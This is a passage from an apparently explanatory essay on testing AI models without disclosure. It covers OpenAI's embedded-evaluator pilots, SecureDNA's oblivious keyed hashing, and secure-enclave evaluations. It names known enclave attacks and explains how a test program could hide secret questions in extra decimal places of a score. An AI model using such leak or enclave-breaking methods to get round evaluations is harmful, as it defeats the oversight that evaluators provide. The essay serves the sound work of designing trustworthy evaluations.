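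The programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

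Contacting employees is particularly difficult. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reproduced by HeadTopics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

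Staff may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful.

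Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right, although OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

An evaluator inside a company who had access to the training data could search it for a test's questions. Epoch had to infer from scores whether OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath. But OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure that Transluce's staff will use on site, so an evaluator searching for a hidden test under those conditions would probably have to put the questions on the developer's computers.

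## Cryptography and secure hardware for testing without disclosure

An evaluator with a secret test and a developer with a secret model could both keep their secrets if a computer compared the two and released only the result. Engineers have built two kinds of system that do roughly this. One uses cryptography to scramble both sides' data so that matches still show up. The other uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can work on data that the computer's operator cannot read.

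### Screening DNA orders without seeing them

A manufacturer that screens its DNA orders needs a list of hazards to compare them with. The list's keeper may not want to share it, because a few entries could be new discoveries that are not yet widely known. The manufacturer doesn't want to send its orders to the keeper either, since they may contain customers' trade secrets. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which deals with both problems. The SecureDNA Foundation launched the system in late 2022.

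SecureDNA relies on a hash function, which turns a piece of DNA into a number that nobody can feasibly turn back into the sequence. Hashing the list isn't enough, because anyone with a copy could hash a guess and check whether the result was on it. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into every hash. The manufacturer needs the same keyed hash for each piece of its order, but it must not have the key, and the keyholders must not see the order.

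An oblivious function solves this, because the key holders apply their key to a number without knowing what it stands for. In the example below, H(x) is the hash of a piece of DNA, *r* is a random number that the manufacturer picks, and *k* is the secret key. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Step | Who does it | Formula | With H(x) = 2, r = 3, k = 5 |
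|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the piece of DNA | Manufacturer | H(x) | 2 |
| Blind it | Manufacturer | H(x)^r | 2^3 = 8 |
| Apply the key | Key holders | H(x)^(rk) | 8^5 = 16 |
| Remove *r* | Manufacturer | H(x)^k | 16^4 = 9 |

The manufacturer removes *r* by raising the reply to the power 4. This works because 2^11 is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. Raising one of these powers to the power 3 and later to the power 4 is the same as raising it to the power 12, which leaves it unchanged. The result should therefore equal 2^5, and it does, because 32 leaves a remainder of 9.

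The key holders see only the 8. That could have come from 2 with *r* = 3, but also from 4 with *r* = 7, and in fact from any number in the cycle except 1. Without *r* they can't tell which. The manufacturer ends up with 9 but not the key. (With numbers this small it could find the key by trying every power of 2, so the real system uses numbers far too large for that.)

The manufacturer then sends the 9 to a database that holds the keyed hash of every hazard, and learns whether there is a match. The database's operator can't turn the 9 back into DNA, but it could notice when the same piece comes up twice, because identical pieces give identical numbers.

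### Splitting the key

Anyone who had both the whole key and the hashed database could test guesses in private, as fast as their computer allowed. SecureDNA avoids this by dividing the key among several servers. Suppose one server holds 2 and another holds 3, which add up to the key of 5. When the manufacturer sends 8 to both, it gets back 18 and 6, the remainders for 8^2 and 8^3. It multiplies these to get 108, which leaves a remainder of 16, as before. No server has seen the whole key. SecureDNA's actual method, Shamir secret sharing, needs only a set number of shares rather than all of them, so the system can keep working if one server fails.

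Because the key is split, every guess has to go through the servers, which can limit how many guesses anyone makes. The shortest entries in the database are about 30 letters of DNA. With four possible letters, there are 4^30, or about 10^18, sequences of that length, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. Query limits are still necessary because somebody could start with a much shorter list of likely guesses. Each answer also reveals a little about the database, as a pass or fail does in scanner certification.

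### A large trial and a flaw in the surrounding software

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA made by manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. Tests on ordinary orders like these can measure how often a screening system stops harmless DNA, but not how many disguised hazards it would miss. Missed hazards were the problem in the 2025 study of redesigned toxins. A customer may have a good reason to order something on the list, and SecureDNA lets a biosafety officer issue an exemption in such cases.

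*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as near real time. The researchers were mainly looking for weaknesses. They did not break the cryptography, but they found that the servers could not reliably check which manufacturer was connecting, so in some circumstances an impostor could have got around the query limits that protect the hazard list. Version 1.1.0 of the software includes their proposed correction.

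The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that hiding the list was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. It also said it relied on monitoring for suspicious behaviour, using software the researchers had not seen. Sherman and colleagues disagreed about the list and pointed out that a much simpler design would do if the list didn't need to be secret. Both views seem reasonable. Most of the list could probably be public, but a custodian would most want to hide the new entries, and a manufacturer can't screen for those without some arrangement of this kind.

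### How a secure enclave works

SecureDNA's comparison is simple because a hashed piece of DNA either matches an entry or doesn't. Testing an AI model requires running the whole model on every question, and purely cryptographic methods are slow at that much calculation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which proves that a model produced the answers attributed to it, as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware.

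A test in a secure enclave goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluator and the developer both read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. A processor starts the program in memory that it keeps encrypted, so the computer's operator can't read it.
3. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If anyone has changed a line, the hashes differ.
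5. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
6. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, and the enclave keeps no copy.

Step 4 distinguishes an enclave from a promise such as zero data retention. The evaluator has to trust the processor's maker and the operator of the signature-checking service, rather than the developer.

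### A rehearsal in 2024

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The trial used Nvidia's H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with an enclave, on Microsoft's cloud service. Neither side risked anything valuable, because GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Claude, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced AISI's confidential tests.

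The researcher who wrote the test program worked with mock versions of the model and questions. Staff on both sides then approved the program without seeing the real data. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing what to run. With a longer program and two legal departments, the process would presumably take much more than half an hour.

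*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cited OpenMined's work with Anthropic, AISI and others as bringing routine outside scrutiny within reach. That was optimistic, at least for this trial, since OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had missed its main goal, which was for two organisations to protect data that was actually confidential.

### What secrecy costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a more complete system and measured its costs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta that anyone can download, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising articles, and responses to toxic messages. Their enclave, on Amazon's cloud service, could use only ordinary processors with limited memory, so they had to compress the model.

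| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives this second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU, both without an enclave. A test of a million tokens (words or parts of words) would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and under an hour and a half on the GPU.

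Most of this overhead came from running without a GPU, and GPUs now have enclaves too. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, while Trask and colleagues put the performance loss on the H100 itself below 5 per cent. Model size is likely to be a more lasting problem. The largest models need many processors working together, which the H100's enclave did not support when Schnabl's team wrote, and the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

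Their system also publishes the attestation in a public log, so a user can later check that the model they are using has the same hash as the one that was tested. Epoch could have used a record like this when it investigated why the released version of o3 scored so much lower than the one OpenAI had announced. The check is weaker if the tested model is a compressed copy, because the user then has to accept that the copy behaves enough like the original.

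### The first tests with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in what it called a first for a proprietary model of this class. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluator could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, ran one test with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either.

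This is an advance on the 2024 trial because both sides put in something they wanted to protect. It doesn't show that companies will do the same with their most valuable models, since Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that was about a year old by then. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud service, so Google physically controlled the machines that held the questions it wasn't supposed to see. The encryption is meant to protect the questions even in that situation, but an evaluator with very sensitive questions might prefer a data centre that belongs to neither side.

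Other fields also need to test without disclosure. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### Broken hardware and talkative programs

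Researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list three attacks: CipherLeaks (2021), which watched encrypted memory for patterns; Heckler (2024), which interrupted the processor at chosen moments; and BadRAM (2025), which made two memory addresses refer to the same place. Smaller leaks are also possible. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed Google's system for running AI on users' private data and found that timing differences might undo some of the protection in a component meant to hide users' network addresses.

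Manufacturers can correct many of these faults, and because an attestation covers the chip's firmware, an evaluator can refuse to use a version with a known flaw. That doesn't help with questions that have already leaked. Running the test on several makes of processor makes a false result harder to forge, but it also makes the questions more likely to leak. Suppose there are three makes, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break all three to forge the same false result on each, and the chance of that is about one in 8,000. But breaking any one of them would expose the questions, and the chance of that rises from 5 per cent with one make to 14 per cent with three.

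Sound hardware will also run a program that leaks secrets. Ten unnecessary decimal places in a score can take ten billion different values, enough to encode any seven letters of a hidden question. Both sides therefore have to read the program closely, and they should agree to round the result. Even a result with no hidden message reveals something about the test, as it would if a laboratory reported it.

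### Who checks the questions and marks the answers

An attestation shows which program and questions produced a score, but it would be just as valid if the answer key were full of errors. The developer would normally be the first to complain about a bad question, but here it can't see the questions. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the evaluator and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so at least one party besides the evaluator reads it. That reader needs to know the subject well and, if the questions are classified, to have a clearance.

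Someone should also look at the answers. In the enclave test of general knowledge, the model's score rose from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent when the researchers left out responses that the marking program could not interpret, which implies that there was about one such response in ten. The researchers could see this because they controlled every part of the test. If the enclave had released only a single score, as it is designed to do, both sides might have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge.

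A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but open-ended answers, such as instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure, are harder because the judge has to read the question and answer together. The evaluator's own experts could do this if the developer let the answers leave the enclave. The developer might refuse, since a rival could train a competing model on enough of them. Another AI model could instead judge the answers inside the enclave. Both sides would have to accept its judgement without seeing its mistakes, so it would be sensible to let a person they both trust read a random sample.

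Tests in which a model acts on its own are harder to run in an enclave. AISI's practice networks for hacking, for example, would also have to fit inside, or the model's commands would keep crossing the enclave's boundary.

### After a failed test

SecureDNA doesn't need to explain its refusals in detail, because a manufacturer that learns an order is hazardous can decline to make it. A developer whose model fails a secret test usually wants to repair the model, so it needs to know what went wrong. An enclave can enforce an agreement about what to disclose, but the two sides still have to reach one, and the description that would most help a programmer fix the model is often the information being kept secret.

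They could agree to release more than a score but less than the full transcript. The program might release the general subject of each failure, or a few questions that the evaluator is willing to retire. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let an auditor examine and alter some of a model's internal activity, with controls on what leaves the enclave. An auditor might then be able to tell a developer which part of the model was involved in a failure without quoting the question. That would be a useful hint, though researchers can't yet reliably use such hints to repair a model.

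In principle, the program could even retrain the model on the secret questions before returning it. The developer couldn't examine the reasons for the change, like the museum's door maker with its unexplained steel plate, and later training might undo it. The developer could also compare the old and new models to find out what had worried the evaluator. And the evaluator would need new questions, because the model would have trained on the old ones.
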